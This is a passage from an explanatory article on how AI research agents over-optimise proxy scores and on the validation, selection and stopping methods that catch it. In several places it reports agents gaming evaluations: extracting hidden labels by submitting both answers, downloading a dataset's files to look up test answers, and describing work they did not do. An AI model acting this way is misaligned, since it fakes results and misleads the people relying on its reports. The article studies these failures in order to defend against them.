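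The best gold-standard score in the study, 0.8819, came from a run whose proxy peaked at only 0.8364. This doesn't show that a proxy score of 0.84 is a good place to stop, because the best result from several hundred programs was probably partly luck, and two repeats of the same set-up scored 0.805 and 0.702. Across the three runs, higher proxy peaks went with lower gold-standard scores, but three unrelated results would fall in that order one time in six.

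The proxy was also misleading about which instructions worked best. Runs with the shortest instructions had an average best proxy score of 0.891, compared with 0.803 for runs with the most elaborate ones. On the gold standard, the best programs from the two groups scored almost the same, at 0.874 and 0.877 respectively.

Selecting programs by proxy score can lower gold-standard scores even without repeated improvement. To test whether repeated improvement caused the failures, Smith collected programs from fresh agents that each made a single attempt and never saw a score. One pool held 114 programs written with elaborate instructions, and the other held 83 scored programs written with shorter ones. Smith simulated drawing random samples from each pool and picking the program with the highest proxy score. Larger samples led to better gold-standard scores in the pool of 83, until the gains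 levelled off, but to worse ones in the pool of 114.

A single program caused the difference. It had the highest proxy score in the pool of 114 but did badly on the gold standard, and it is selected from every sample that contains it. Random samples of 15 different programs include it 13% of the time, and samples of 60 include it 53% of the time. The other pool had no such program. One bad program out of 197 is too little evidence to conclude that shorter instructions are safer, but it shows that selecting by proxy score can pick a program that does badly on the gold standard, even without any iteration.

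All of these results come from one author, one language model (GLM-4.7) and one task. Smith preregistered the peak proxy score as the main outcome, not the gold-standard score. The study is good evidence that a proxy can fail in this way, but a poor basis for estimating how often it will.

### A correlation of 0.88 that hid the break

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that trained a 30-billion-parameter language model for a logical puzzle contest run by NVIDIA. In each round, one agent repeated the standard training to measure the noise, and seven others each tried a different kind of change. The proxy was an internal score on development puzzles, and the outside measure was the contest's public leaderboard.

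| Round | What the system did | Internal score | Leaderboard score | Change in internal score | Change in leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Started from a method written by people | 0.79 | 0.80 | – | – |
| 1 | Improved basic training settings | 0.82 | 0.82 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| 2 | Combined the improvements | 0.84 | 0.84 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| 3 | Worked on the weakest kind of puzzle | 0.93 | 0.85 | +0.09 | +0.01 |
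| 4 | Looked for changes that would carry over to the leaderboard | 0.89 | 0.86 | −0.04 | +0.01 |

Over all five rounds, the internal and leaderboard scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.88 and a rank correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between their four round-to-round changes is exactly zero. The first two figures alone would therefore make the proxy look more reliable than it was. From round 0 to round 2, the internal score rose by 0.05 and the leaderboard score by 0.04. The internal score then rose by another 0.09, but the leaderboard score rose by only 0.01. After that, the internal score fell while the leaderboard score rose.

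The overall correlation is high because both scores ended higher than they started, as almost any two measures do in a successful run. It is also very uncertain. For five points, the interval formula from the previous section gives a range from about −0.03 to 0.99, and the formula assumes independent points, which successive rounds are not. During a run, plotting the two scores side by side and comparing their latest changes is more informative.

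The system could detect the break because it compared the scores after every round. One agent collected the results, fetched the leaderboard scores and filled in a report with a fixed section on how well the results and leaderboard scores agreed. A coordinating agent, separate from the eight that ran the experiments, then used the report to rewrite the search instructions for the next round.

The system had found ways to raise the internal score to between 0.93 and 0.94, mainly by improving performance on equation puzzles, which had been stuck at about 0.65 and now reached as much as 0.82. The leaderboard score stayed between 0.84 and 0.85. In a follow-up test, the system gave equations less weight in training, and the internal score for equations fell but the leaderboard score did not. Equations were therefore probably not limiting the leaderboard score, although they looked like the obvious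 weakness.

The coordinating agent then asked for changes that might lower the internal score while raising the leaderboard score, such as changing the mix of puzzle types in the training data. It also told the other agents to distrust gains on the internal score until an outside check confirmed them. The next round scored 0.86 on the leaderboard, against 0.87 for the top human entry, and the system ranked eighth of about 4,000.

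Shi and colleagues regard the change of policy as a discovery by the system, which is partly fair because nobody told it which kind of puzzle was misleading. But people had built the comparison into every round and had given the coordinating agent permanent instructions to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and the gap between the scores as a signal.

In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), the agent could change only the training settings, not how its work was evaluated, and it never questioned its metric. It helped to report several metrics, explain why each mattered and have people check between runs, but these steps did not solve the problem. Together, the two cases suggest that a system is more likely to notice a failing proxy if it regularly receives an outside score and is allowed to act on it.

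This was a single campaign that nobody has repeated, and a gain of 0.01 is the smallest that scores with two decimals can show. The leaderboard also guided the search, so it was no longer a fully independent test by the end. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) states the general rule that held-out results become part of the feedback if they influence a later revision, and that revision then needs a fresh held-out evaluation.

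### An average that improves while one region fails

An outside score that averages over very different cases can also hide a break. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) asked an agent to improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns around the world. The agent could use inputs such as dryness, rainfall, temperature and plant growth, but could not write separate rules for named regions.

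The existing model predicted too much burning in several regions that have few fires. The obvious fix is to lower the predictions, but this also affects the boreal forests of the far north, which really do burn. In one run, the agent produced two versions of the same kind of formula:

| Version | Global score | Change in boreal score |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 |
| Gentle | 0.6767 | −0.004 |

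The difference in global score is within the noise, but the difference in boreal score is large. An average can hide damage of this size. Suppose boreal forest made up 5% of the global score. A fall of 0.086 there would lower the global score by 0.0043, and an average gain of 0.005 everywhere else would more than offset it.

Srinivasan and Paragiri therefore require an audit of each serious candidate before anyone accepts it. The audit records which regions improved, got worse or stayed the same, and how each component of the score moved. It then has to identify a permitted input, such as rainfall, that separates the regions that improved from those that got worse, and test whether it really does. At the end, the candidate gets one of five labels. The examples here apply them to cell counting:

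| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Score winner | Has the best average but fails in a part that matters | Counts sparse images perfectly and merges cells in crowded ones |
| Defended candidate | Holds up on average and in each part | Removes specks in every kind of image |
| Trade-off | Repairs one part and damages another | Finds more faint cells but splits large ones |
| Informative failure | Rules out a direction | Sharpens the images and adds specks everywhere |
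| Rejected shortcut | Gets its score in an unacceptable way | Looks up the counts instead of analysing the images |

The most useful part for whoever continues the work is the test of whether any available input separates the good cases from the bad ones. If a program fails only in crowded images, the biologist can look for a method that treats those images differently. If no input separates the cases, the agent may need more data rather than more attempts.

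A separate program enforces the audit. It starts the agent, waits until the result files are complete, and sends a summary to another language model that acts as a judge. Depending on the judge's answer, the program does nothing, sends the agent a correction, or restarts the agent if it has declared itself finished. In the fire run, the judge rejected the aggressive version and the run ended with the gentle version.

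Srinivasan and Paragiri argue that an agent optimising a score is in a poor position to notice that the score is wrong. The fire case is consistent with this, but it is only one clean run, and they leave open how often the audit would change an outcome. The judge was also the same model as the agent, GPT-5.5, so the two could share blind spots about fire or forests. The judge did, however, have the regional scores and was told to consider them.

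Checking many subgroups makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent regions and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is 64%. It is better to decide beforehand which regions matter and how large a fall is unacceptable, using repeated runs of the unchanged program to measure the noise.

### How often the link breaks

Optimising a proxy ends badly less often than the three cases might suggest. In *Scientist World* (2026), AI systems tried to improve on methods from published papers, using one set of data during the work and another for the final score. The gains on the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.57 when the systems modified an existing method and 0.69 when they designed a new one. A gain during the work turned into a loss on the final data in 8% and 5% of runs, respectively.

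An agent's instructions and access to data strongly affect how much it overfits to the validation score. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, found little sign of overfitting when they told agents to try a range of approaches and let the metric decide. In another experiment, they gave agents the validation data itself and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score.

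In both studies the two scores measured the same quantity on different examples. A proxy such as outline smoothness, which measures something else, could fail more often. An ordinary project probably needs only a few checks during the run, and more when the proxy is indirect or the agent is under strong pressure to raise it.

### Gold-standard checks on a schedule

The most direct check is to score the current best candidate against the gold standard at fixed intervals, perhaps after every ten candidates, and save each program checked. A fixed schedule matters because people tend to check when they are worried, and they have little reason to worry while the proxy score is rising. In the motif run that fell to 0.699, a check midway through would have saved a program that scored 0.844.

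The number of examples in each check determines what it can detect. If accuracy varies between images as in the earlier example of small validation sets (a standard deviation of 0.10), the difference between two programs' average scores on *n* images has a standard error of

0.10 × √(2/*n*).

With 20 images the standard error is 0.032, so she would easily see the 0.18 drop in accuracy from candidate B to candidate D but could miss the 0.05 drop from B to C. With 100 images the standard error is 0.014, and she would probably detect both.

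Percentages can make a small check look more convincing than it is. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system with 81 development cases and 19 held-out cases. The pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the development set and 10.5 on the held-out set, and the paper treats the close match as evidence that the improvement was general. But 10.5 points is only two of the 19 cases, and one case more or fewer would have made the gain about 16 or 5 points. The paper's other held-out sets had only four to eight cases, and it rightly concludes that these can reveal little except gross failure.

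If the images have no labels, a scientist has to inspect 200 results to make ten checks of 20 images each. The scientist can save effort by checking less often early on and more often once the proxy moves beyond its tested range.

### Wear on the gold set

Every check also reveals something about the gold-standard data. If the results influence what the agent tries next, the agent can gradually fit its work to those examples, and the gold-standard score becomes less trustworthy. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) identifies three reasons why a system accepts changes that are not real improvements: it picks the luckiest of several candidates, it tests so many times that an error becomes likely, and it designs new candidates in response to earlier results on the same data. Fresh data for every round would prevent only the last of these.

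Agents can also deliberately extract information from the scores. In a case from *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, agents submitted both possible labels for a hidden example and compared the scores to find out which was right.

A simple protection is to tell the agent less. Bertran, Roth and Wu told agents only whether each new model had beaten the best so far, without giving the score. Across eight datasets, agents with this one-bit feedback did as well as agents that saw the full score, or better. The restriction also makes it possible to calculate a limit on the wear. If *n* is the number of examples, the error in the measured score after the *j*th improvement is, with high probability, at most

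ε*ⱼ* = √(ln(2*Nⱼ*/δ*ⱼ*) / (2*n*)),

where *Nⱼ* is the number of different sequences of answers that could have led there and δ*ⱼ* is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 5,000 examples and up to 50 attempts, the limit grows from 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh.

With 100 examples, the same formula gives 17 and 33 points, so it guarantees almost nothing for a typical laboratory. These are worst-case limits, and the actual effect is usually much smaller. Still, someone with 100 labelled images can't rely on the formula and should keep some of the images out of the run entirely, for the final selection.

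Sun and colleagues also return only the decision to accept or reject a change, and demand stronger evidence as the run goes on. Their test counts how many examples the new version wins among those on which the old and new versions give different results. Suppose each round has one new candidate and the risk of any false acceptance in the whole run is 5%. In the first round, a candidate could pass by winning seven out of seven such examples, if the test uses the whole error allowance for that round. By the tenth round, after three accepted changes, a candidate would need to win 22 out of 22.

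In a 200-round test on classifying forest cover, up to 20.7% of the changes that other methods accepted were not real improvements, while this method accepted no such changes. Its final programs were within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives. But the test sets had 2,000 or 10,000 examples, and with 100 the method would reject many real improvements.

Telling the agent less also has a drawback. Shi and colleagues' system could find the misleading puzzles because it saw the leaderboard scores, and a simple yes or no would not have been enough. In a laboratory, a person can look at the detailed results and tell the agent only whether to continue, stop or try something else. Even that gives the agent some information, so the person should not do this after every candidate.

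### Testing one change at a time

When a check shows that the proxy and gold-standard scores have diverged, the next step is to find which edit caused it. An agent often makes several changes at once, and comparing the first and last programs doesn't separate their effects. A single-change probe applies one edit to a saved program and measures both scores before and after.

It helps to move the score in both directions, as the puzzle-solving system did when it first improved the equation score and then let it fall. The biologist could blur candidate B slightly, which would make the outlines smoother and the count worse, then remove the blur from candidate C and see whether the count recovers. If it does, blurring is very likely the cause, and she can forbid it or add a penalty for merged cells.

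A probe needs as much computing time as any other trial. That is seconds for a cell-counting program, but Shi and colleagues describe training runs that took weeks on expensive hardware. Probing edits one at a time can also miss damage that two edits cause only in combination. It is usually best to probe only the edits that raised the proxy most, and to include an unchanged repeat to measure the noise.

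### Deciding when to stop

A stopping rule should be written down before the run, because it is hard to stop while the proxy score is still rising. One reasonable rule is to stop optimising the proxy if it has risen at two checks in a row while the gold-standard score has not. The agent then goes back to the saved program with the best gold-standard score.

Requiring two checks reduces false alarms. If a real improvement equals the standard error of the difference, a single check will show no gain about one time in six. But waiting for a second check means more work on a proxy that may already have failed.

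Stopping work on the proxy does not have to end the project. If Shi and colleagues' system had shut down after round 3, it would have missed its best leaderboard score. A better rule, already in its permanent instructions, was to switch to a different kind of change when the leaderboard score stalled for two rounds.

Agents can also stop too early. Srinivasan and Paragiri found that theirs tended to accept the first formula that looked defensible and write the final report. In one run, the outside program blocked an agent from stopping with a candidate whose score was within noise of the starting point. In another, it forced a further search that found nothing better, and the run ended with the original model. The extra search used computing time but did not produce a false improvement.

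### Sudden gains

A sudden jump in the proxy is worth checking immediately rather than at the next scheduled check. The clearest warnings in these cases were a score above the maximum possible accuracy and a rapid rise on puzzles that had been stuck for several rounds. The biologist can first open the output to see whether it contains what it should, then run the program on a few real images, compare the subgroups, and look at the edit that caused the jump.

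Late jumps are more suspicious than early ones, because Smith found that improvements became less likely as the run went on, under every set of instructions. Sudden gains can still be real. In Smith's earlier search, which used real data, the score jumped from 0.312 to 0.565 and then to 0.709 within the first 11 experiments. The search eventually produced a program that beat STREME, a standard tool, by 0.842 to 0.803 on 132 factors. It kept nearly the same lead after Smith removed the 15 factors that had guided the search. A rule that rejected large gains would have discarded those advances, so a jump should be inspected rather than automatically rejected.

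## Selecting the final result: validation scores and hidden tests

When a run ends, an agent may have hundreds of saved candidates and must submit one. The best possible proxy applies the gold standard's formula to other labelled data of the same kind. Apart from bugs, the validation score then differs from the held-out test score only because the two are computed on different examples. Even so, agents that submit the candidate with the highest validation score often miss a better one. This fits with Zheng and colleagues' collection, in which validation scores ordered 72.2% of pairs correctly. Researchers disagree about the cause, and the remedy depends on it.

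### Contests as a testing ground

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) tests AI agents on 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. Kaggle often keeps test labels secret even after a contest ends, so the researchers usually set aside 10% of the published training data as a new test set. An agent has 24 hours to produce a file of predictions. It can check the file's format but never learns its test score. The researchers compare that score with the contest's human leaderboard and award medals by Kaggle's rules. In a contest with 1,000 or more teams, for example, a bronze medal requires a place in the top 10%. The main result is the medal rate, the percentage of attempts that win any medal.

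Kaggle shows contestants a public leaderboard during a contest and ranks them on a private one at the end. Chan and colleagues used the private rankings because they found submissions sometimes overfit the public leaderboard.

The best agent in 2024 had a medal rate of 16.9%. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best rate was over 60% by early 2026. It also reports that the benchmark's leaderboard has paused new submissions, partly over concern that some agents had access to solutions to the contests used to test them. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) repaired four contests with known faults. In three of them, the files given to agents contained the hidden test answers or data that revealed them.

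### What choosing by validation score costs

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) studied four agents on 22 of the benchmark's easier contests. Each agent wrote programs, scored them and built on the promising ones. The validation score was the average result from five-fold cross-validation, in which a program splits the training data into five parts, trains on four, predicts the fifth, and repeats this until it has predicted every part.

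To measure how much this proxy hurt performance, the researchers replaced the validation scores with the hidden test scores, first only for the final choice and then for the whole search. Using test scores for the final choice alone raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the agent. This is a large gain, since their best agent normally won a medal in about 47% of attempts. Using test scores throughout raised the rate by 9.4 to 16.6 points. The final choice accounted for all of that gain for two agents and more than 60% of it for the other two. The search guided by validation scores had mostly produced better candidates, but choosing by those scores at the end missed them.

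Real agents can't choose by test score, and the 9 to 13 point difference probably overstates how much a better selection method could gain. The candidate with the highest test score out of many is partly lucky on the test set, just as the one with the highest validation score is partly lucky on the validation data. The difference would probably have been smaller on a second batch of test data.

An easy remedy in a contest that allows several entries is to submit more than one. When Toledo and colleagues took the three candidates with the highest validation scores and counted only the best of them, performance rose by about 10 points. A laboratory that needs a single analysis can't pick the best of the three without further labels, but the result shows that good candidates usually ranked near the top.

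The researchers also followed one of the four agents, AIDE, over 24 hours. Its medal rate kept rising when judged by its own validation scores, while its real medal rate levelled off and then fell slightly. The researchers call this "systematic overfitting", but they also attribute the gap to the limited number of validation examples, which is a different explanation.

### How much luck alone can explain

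Suppose a program classifies 80% of cells correctly. If the biologist measures its accuracy on 1,000 examples, the standard error is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000) = 0.0126,

or about 1.3 percentage points. Now suppose an agent has 100 candidates that are all exactly this good, and that their chance errors are independent. The highest of the 100 validation scores will on average be 2.51 standard errors, or about 3.2 points, too high. It will look like an 83% program and then get 80% right on new data.

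Errors are not independent when every candidate faces the same examples, because hard examples tend to defeat them all. If the chance errors of any two candidates have correlation *r*, the winner's score is too high by

2.51 × 1.26 × √(1 − *r*)

points on average. That is 1.6 points if *r* = 0.75 and 1.0 if *r* = 0.9.

If the candidates are all equally good, the submitted candidate's score can be inflated without a selection gap. A gap arises when their true quality varies and chance errors in the validation scores lead the agent to submit a candidate that isn't the best. Suppose the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point and the chance errors are independent. The correlation between validation score and true accuracy is then 0.62. Under the normal model used earlier, the submitted candidate is on average 1.6 points better than a random one, while the best candidate is 2.5 points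 better, so the selection gap is about 1 point. With 10,000 validation examples instead of 1,000, the gap would be about 0.2 points.

### Overfitting or noise

One view is that reusing the same validation data causes the damage, because the agent gradually fits its work to those examples. The damage should then grow as the search goes on, and using fresh data for the final choice should help considerably. The other view is that the scores are unreliable, so candidates with a lucky data split or faulty scoring code get high scores and are kept. In that case, consistent measurement should fix most of the problem, however long the agent searches.

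The dispute is partly about terminology, because researchers who study model selection have long used "overfitting" to include picking whichever of many candidates scored best by luck. But someone setting up an agent still needs to know whether to work on getting new data or on improving the scoring.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2025 study, designed their agent AIRA2 partly to find out. Its scoring protocol has five steps:

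1. Before the search starts, the researchers make the 80/10/10 split (training, scoring candidates, final choice) at random. They do this once, and every candidate in every repeat of the run uses the same split.
2. The agents see the labels for the training data only.
3. Separate software, outside the agents' control, runs and scores each finished program.
4. The agent learns the score on the first 10% and nothing else, and the search continues from there.
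5. After the search ends, the software submits the candidate with the best score on the last 10%, which has played no part until then.

The submitted program is run on the contest's test set without being retrained on the reserved labels, so the agents do without a fifth of their training data.

The third step guards against scoring bugs. In a contest to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, one agent's program reported a perfect error of 0.0. The program had stored the true outcomes as text but configured the scoring function for numbers, so the function returned 0.0 whatever the predictions were. A search that accepts such a score will keep that program as its best candidate indefinitely.

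Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 on 30 contests with the protocol and without it. Without it, the agents made their own validation splits and reported their own scores. The researchers measured success mainly by percentile rank,

100 × (*N* − *R*) / (*N* − 1),

where *R* is the agent's place among *N* entries. They preferred this to the medal rate because a small chance difference near a medal threshold can decide whether an attempt counts as a success.

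| Time | With the protocol | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 43.4 | 16.5 |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 56.8 | 15.0 |
| 72 hours | 76.0 | 56.3 | 19.7 |

Each average has a standard error of about 4 points. In their discussion, the researchers credit the protocol with slightly smaller gains of 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72. Without the protocol, two more days of searching brought no improvement.

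This comparison shows that the protocol works but not why, because the protocol fixes the split, hides labels, blocks faulty or self-serving scores and brings in new data for the final choice all at once. The better evidence for the noise explanation comes from runs that did use the protocol. In those runs, test performance kept improving whether the winner was chosen by the scoring set or by the untouched one, and the difference between the two choices was marginal. If the agents had overfitted the scoring set, choosing by it should have given clearly worse results, and the results should have deteriorated over time. The timing also fits the noise explanation, because most of the protocol's advantage was already there after 3 hours, when the agents had had less opportunity to adapt to the validation data.

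The earlier calculation shows why the untouched set made so little difference. If chance is the only source of error, a fresh set of 1,000 examples is as noisy as the old one, so choosing by either gives the same expected result, 1.6 points above average. Averaging the scores from both sets raises this to 1.9, because the chance errors partly cancel. A fresh set of the same size is better than the old one only if the search has adapted to the old one.

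The submitted candidates were still about 4 percentile points below those with the best test scores. In these contests, unreliable scoring explains most of the loss better than overfitting does, but Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that real overfitting may appear as agents get more computing power.

Hiding labels also works only if the agent can't get them elsewhere. On a different set of 20 research tasks, AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11, but the researchers read its programs and found that only six of those successes were clean. In a task that involved answering questions about financial reports, the agent downloaded the dataset's original files and looked up the test answers. It scored a perfect 1.0, compared with a published best of 0.78.

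### Why agents may overfit so little

People have reused the same test sets for years with less harm than theory allows. Bertran and colleagues, in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, cite a 2019 analysis that compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle contests and found little sign of substantial overfitting. They propose that successful methods usually have short descriptions, which limits how closely these methods can fit the quirks of a validation set.

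The reasoning is a counting argument. Suppose that everything an agent learned from the validation set fits into a short message, and that a second agent builds a model from that message and the training data alone. There are only so many possible messages, so only so many models could have resulted. A model may look much better than it is by luck, but this becomes likely only when there are very many models to choose from. For messages of up to *B* tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of *V*, with *n* validation examples, the difference between the measured and true error rates is at most

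√(((*B* + 1) ln *V* + ln(2/δ)) / (2*n*))

with probability at least 1 − δ.

To test the idea, the researchers let one agent search freely using validation scores on each of eight datasets. Another agent then compressed its method into a prompt of at most 32 tokens, using shorthand for choices such as the type of network and the training settings. A fresh agent received that prompt and the training data, but not the first agent's code or the validation set. The fresh agent came within 5% of the first agent's score, or beat it, at 38 of the 41 points where the first agent had improved. With an empty prompt it only reached the level of a first attempt, so its results depended on the information in the prompt. In one language-modelling task, 16 tokens were enough, and performance dropped sharply at 8.

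The method can also expose overfitting. In the experiment where agents had the validation data, the inflated gains disappeared when a fresh agent worked from a short prompt. Flagging every checkpoint whose validation score could not be reproduced from 128 tokens caught all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64. A laboratory that doubts a surprisingly good result could describe the method behind it in a line or two, give that description and the training data to a fresh agent, and check whether the agent reproduces the score.

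The formal guarantee is much weaker than the experimental result. With 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 validation examples, the formula allows a difference of about 20 percentage points at 95% confidence. Bertran and colleagues call the guarantee loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely, while real prompts draw on a small set of technical terms. The guarantee also applies only to the fresh agent's model, not the original one.

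Their one-bit feedback does give a guarantee for the original model. With a sharper version of the earlier formula, the limits for classification tasks with 5,000 to 50,000 validation examples were between 0.6 and 2.5 points, and they observed differences of at most 1.9 points between validation and held-out scores. The argument also assumes that the language model was not trained on the validation data.

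### How the search method affects the gap

Brilliantov and colleagues measured the selection gap for five ways of organising a search. All five used the language model GLM 5.2 and had 24 hours per attempt on 29 contests in their original, unrepaired form. The scores are the percentage of human entries the agent beat, first for the candidate with the best validation score and then for the one with the best test score.

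| Method | How it works | Submitted | Best available | Selection gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malena | One agent works in a single long session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 (0.8–3.2) |
| Chain | Each attempt revises the latest one | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 (1.4–2.9) |
| Greedy | Each attempt revises the one with the best validation score | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 (1.0–5.1) |
| UCB1 | Balances high scores against less-explored candidates | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 (2.5–5.4) |
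| Best-of-N | Every attempt starts from scratch | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 (4.3–9.6) |

The best candidates from Malena and Best-of-N were almost equally good, but Malena's submissions scored 5 points higher. Nearly all of that difference came from the final selection. Selection can also limit the benefit of more searching. On 14 contests, running three Malena sessions in parallel raised the best available score from 69.3 to 71.8, but the submitted score rose only from 66.5 to 67.8.

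The researchers then tried three ways of shrinking the gap for Best-of-N, with 12 hours per attempt. The first added strict validation guidelines to the instructions. The second scored candidates on a hidden validation set. In the third, an initial agent built a simple baseline program with a careful validation split, and all later attempts started from that program.

| Change | Submitted | Best available | Selection gap (95% interval) |
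|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 (3.7–7.4) |
| Strict guidelines | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 (0.9–7.3) |
| Hidden validation set | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 (2.4–5.9) |
| Shared baseline | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 (1.1–2.9) |

The shared baseline had by far the smallest selection gap and also the worst submissions. A small gap alone means little, since an agent that produces only one candidate has a gap of zero. The strict guidelines were the only change that improved the submitted result, and the gain of about 1 point is well within the uncertainty.

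Brilliantov and colleagues draw no firm conclusion, because the intervals are too wide and they did not test the mechanism. They suspect the main problem is that scores from independent attempts are not comparable. An agent working in one session scores all its candidates on the same split, while independent attempts each design their own, so a candidate can win because its split happened to be easy. If they are right, the gap should grow with the number of different validation procedures, regardless of the number of candidates.

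Their figures for the hidden validation set fit this explanation only loosely. That set gave every attempt the same examples, yet the gap fell only from 5.4 to 4.5. The shared baseline may instead have worked because programs that start from the same code resemble one another, so choosing the wrong one lowers the score less. The lower ceiling supports this explanation, but the data can't confirm it or rule it out.

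Hidden validation helped little here, while AIRA2 gained 15 points or more from its protocol. One likely reason is that AIRA2 builds each new program on earlier ones that scored well, so a false score can misdirect the rest of the search. In Best-of-N the attempts are independent, so a false score can only affect the final choice. Hidden validation also reduced the training data in both studies, and Best-of-N had less to gain in return.

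### Setting up the final choice

Every candidate should be scored on the same validation examples, and someone other than the agent should choose them. Using the same examples makes comparisons fairer and more precise. Suppose two programs are each about 80% accurate, and on 10% of 1,000 shared examples one is right and the other is wrong. The standard error of the difference in their accuracy is then about 1.0 point, compared with 1.8 if each were tested on a separate set of 1,000 examples.

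One fixed split is enough when there are plenty of labels, but when there are few, it is better to use several fixed splits, such as the same five folds for every candidate, because every label then contributes to the score. Using five folds takes about five times as much training. The extra splits won't help if each program draws its own folds or calculates its own score, as the agents in the 2025 study did.

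The split also has to resemble the way scientists will use the program. Jin and colleagues describe a contest to predict whether online comments break a given rule, whose test set includes rules absent from the training data. A sensible way to validate a program for this contest is to hold out one rule at a time. Similarly, a biologist who wants to analyse new microscope slides should hold out whole slides, since two images from one slide may be nearly the same.

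How much data to reserve for evaluation depends on the smallest difference that matters. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 4.0 percentage points with 100 examples, 2.0 with 400, 1.3 with 1,000 and 0.4 with 10,000. Once the standard error is well below that difference, additional labeled examples are more useful for training.

AIRA2's two sets of 10% make sense with thousands of labels, but they would leave a laboratory with 100 labelled images only ten in each. The laboratory might do better to use 80 images for training and cross-validation during the search, and keep 20 for choosing among the five best candidates at the end. Luck affects a choice among five less than a choice among 100, because the highest of five normal draws averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for the highest of 100. If the candidates score about the same on the 20 images, the biologist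 can average each one's new score with its search score, giving more weight to the one based on more images. The shortlist should also include the starting program, since Bertran and colleagues cite a large reanalysis of automatic tuning in which the tuned settings were sometimes worse than the defaults.

When the top candidates are too close to call, combining their predictions can be safer than picking one. If *k* programs have errors of equal size with correlation *c*, averaging their outputs multiplies the typical error by

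√((1 + (*k* − 1)*c*) / *k*).

For three programs this is 0.82 if *c* = 0.5 but 0.97 if *c* = 0.9, so averaging near-copies barely helps. Averaging suits outputs such as counts and probabilities, but someone should first check that none of the programs is broken.

In the cell-counting example, candidate B finds 104 cells for every 100 real ones and candidate C finds 91. Averaging the two gives 97.5, which is closer to 100 than either. But an agent that selects by smoothness would average its three smoothest candidates, C, D and E, and get 77, which is worse than its first attempt. A fixed split or more hidden images would not change this, just as more synthetic factors would not have replaced real DNA for Smith's motif-finding agents.

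## Judging and reporting whether the agent succeeded

After an agent submits its candidate, someone has to decide whether the run worked, and the first evidence available is usually the agent's own account. If the proxy has drifted from the gold standard, that account can lead to the wrong decision even when every score in it is accurate. Agents also sometimes describe work they did not do, and improving the proxy will not fix that.

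### Four wrong verdicts

The five cell-counting programs from the first section are enough to produce all the common mistakes, if the biologist sees only the smoothness scores:

| Wrong verdict | What the biologist sees | What the hand counts show |
|---|---|---|
| A failed run counts as a success | An agent goes from A to E and smoothness rises from 0.60 to 0.90 | Accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.62 |
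| A useful run gets rejected | An agent starts with C, submits B, and smoothness falls from 0.75 to 0.70 | Accuracy rose from 0.91 to 0.96 |
| Agents end up in the wrong order | The agent that submits E beats the one that submits B | B is better by 0.34 |
| Iteration passes for progress | Three rounds of work from B to E, each with a higher score | Each round made the count worse |

Smith's motif search came close to the third mistake, since the shortest instructions clearly scored best on the proxy but roughly tied with the most elaborate ones on real data. *Beyond Execution* (2026) warns of the first two mistakes in attempts to reproduce published research. A script can run without errors and print plausible numbers without implementing the method it is supposed to test, and its output may then support a false hypothesis or count against a valid one.

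How far to trust a pass depends partly on how hard the task is. Suppose a share π of runs truly succeed, and the proxy passes a share *s* of the successes and a share *f* of the failures. The share of passes that are real is

π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*).

If a proxy passes 90% of successful runs (*s* = 0.9) and 40% of failed ones (*f* = 0.4), 69% of its passes are real successes when half of all runs succeed, but only 20% are when one run in ten succeeds. A laboratory that was happy with its proxy on easy images could therefore get mostly false successes on hard ones, even if the proxy's error rates stayed the same.

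Wrongly rejected runs are harder to notice because people seldom go back to them. Fa and Culjak (2026) show how a negative result can mislead in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*. They gave two agents the same US health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer depressive symptoms, and the other to find no link, using only defensible methods. The first agent found that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (*p* = 0.0006). The second found almost no relation (*p* = 0.855).

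Fa and Culjak present these as conflicting conclusions. In the same units, however, the second agent's 95% interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was too imprecise to rule out so small an effect, so it doesn't refute the first. The first result could still be wrong for other reasons, since a survey can't show that vitamin D affects mood. Fa and Culjak's remedy is sensible either way. An agent that can easily produce an analysis can also easily try to refute it, and the report should include its best attempt.

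### A loop that recorded only improvements

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, measured how reliably an agent judges its own work. The task was to edit a website's sign-up page rather than to do scientific analysis, but the cycle of making, judging and keeping changes was much the same. A simulator calculated how many of a fixed group of artificial users would sign up, based on features such as page size and the number of steps. The agent had no access to the simulator.

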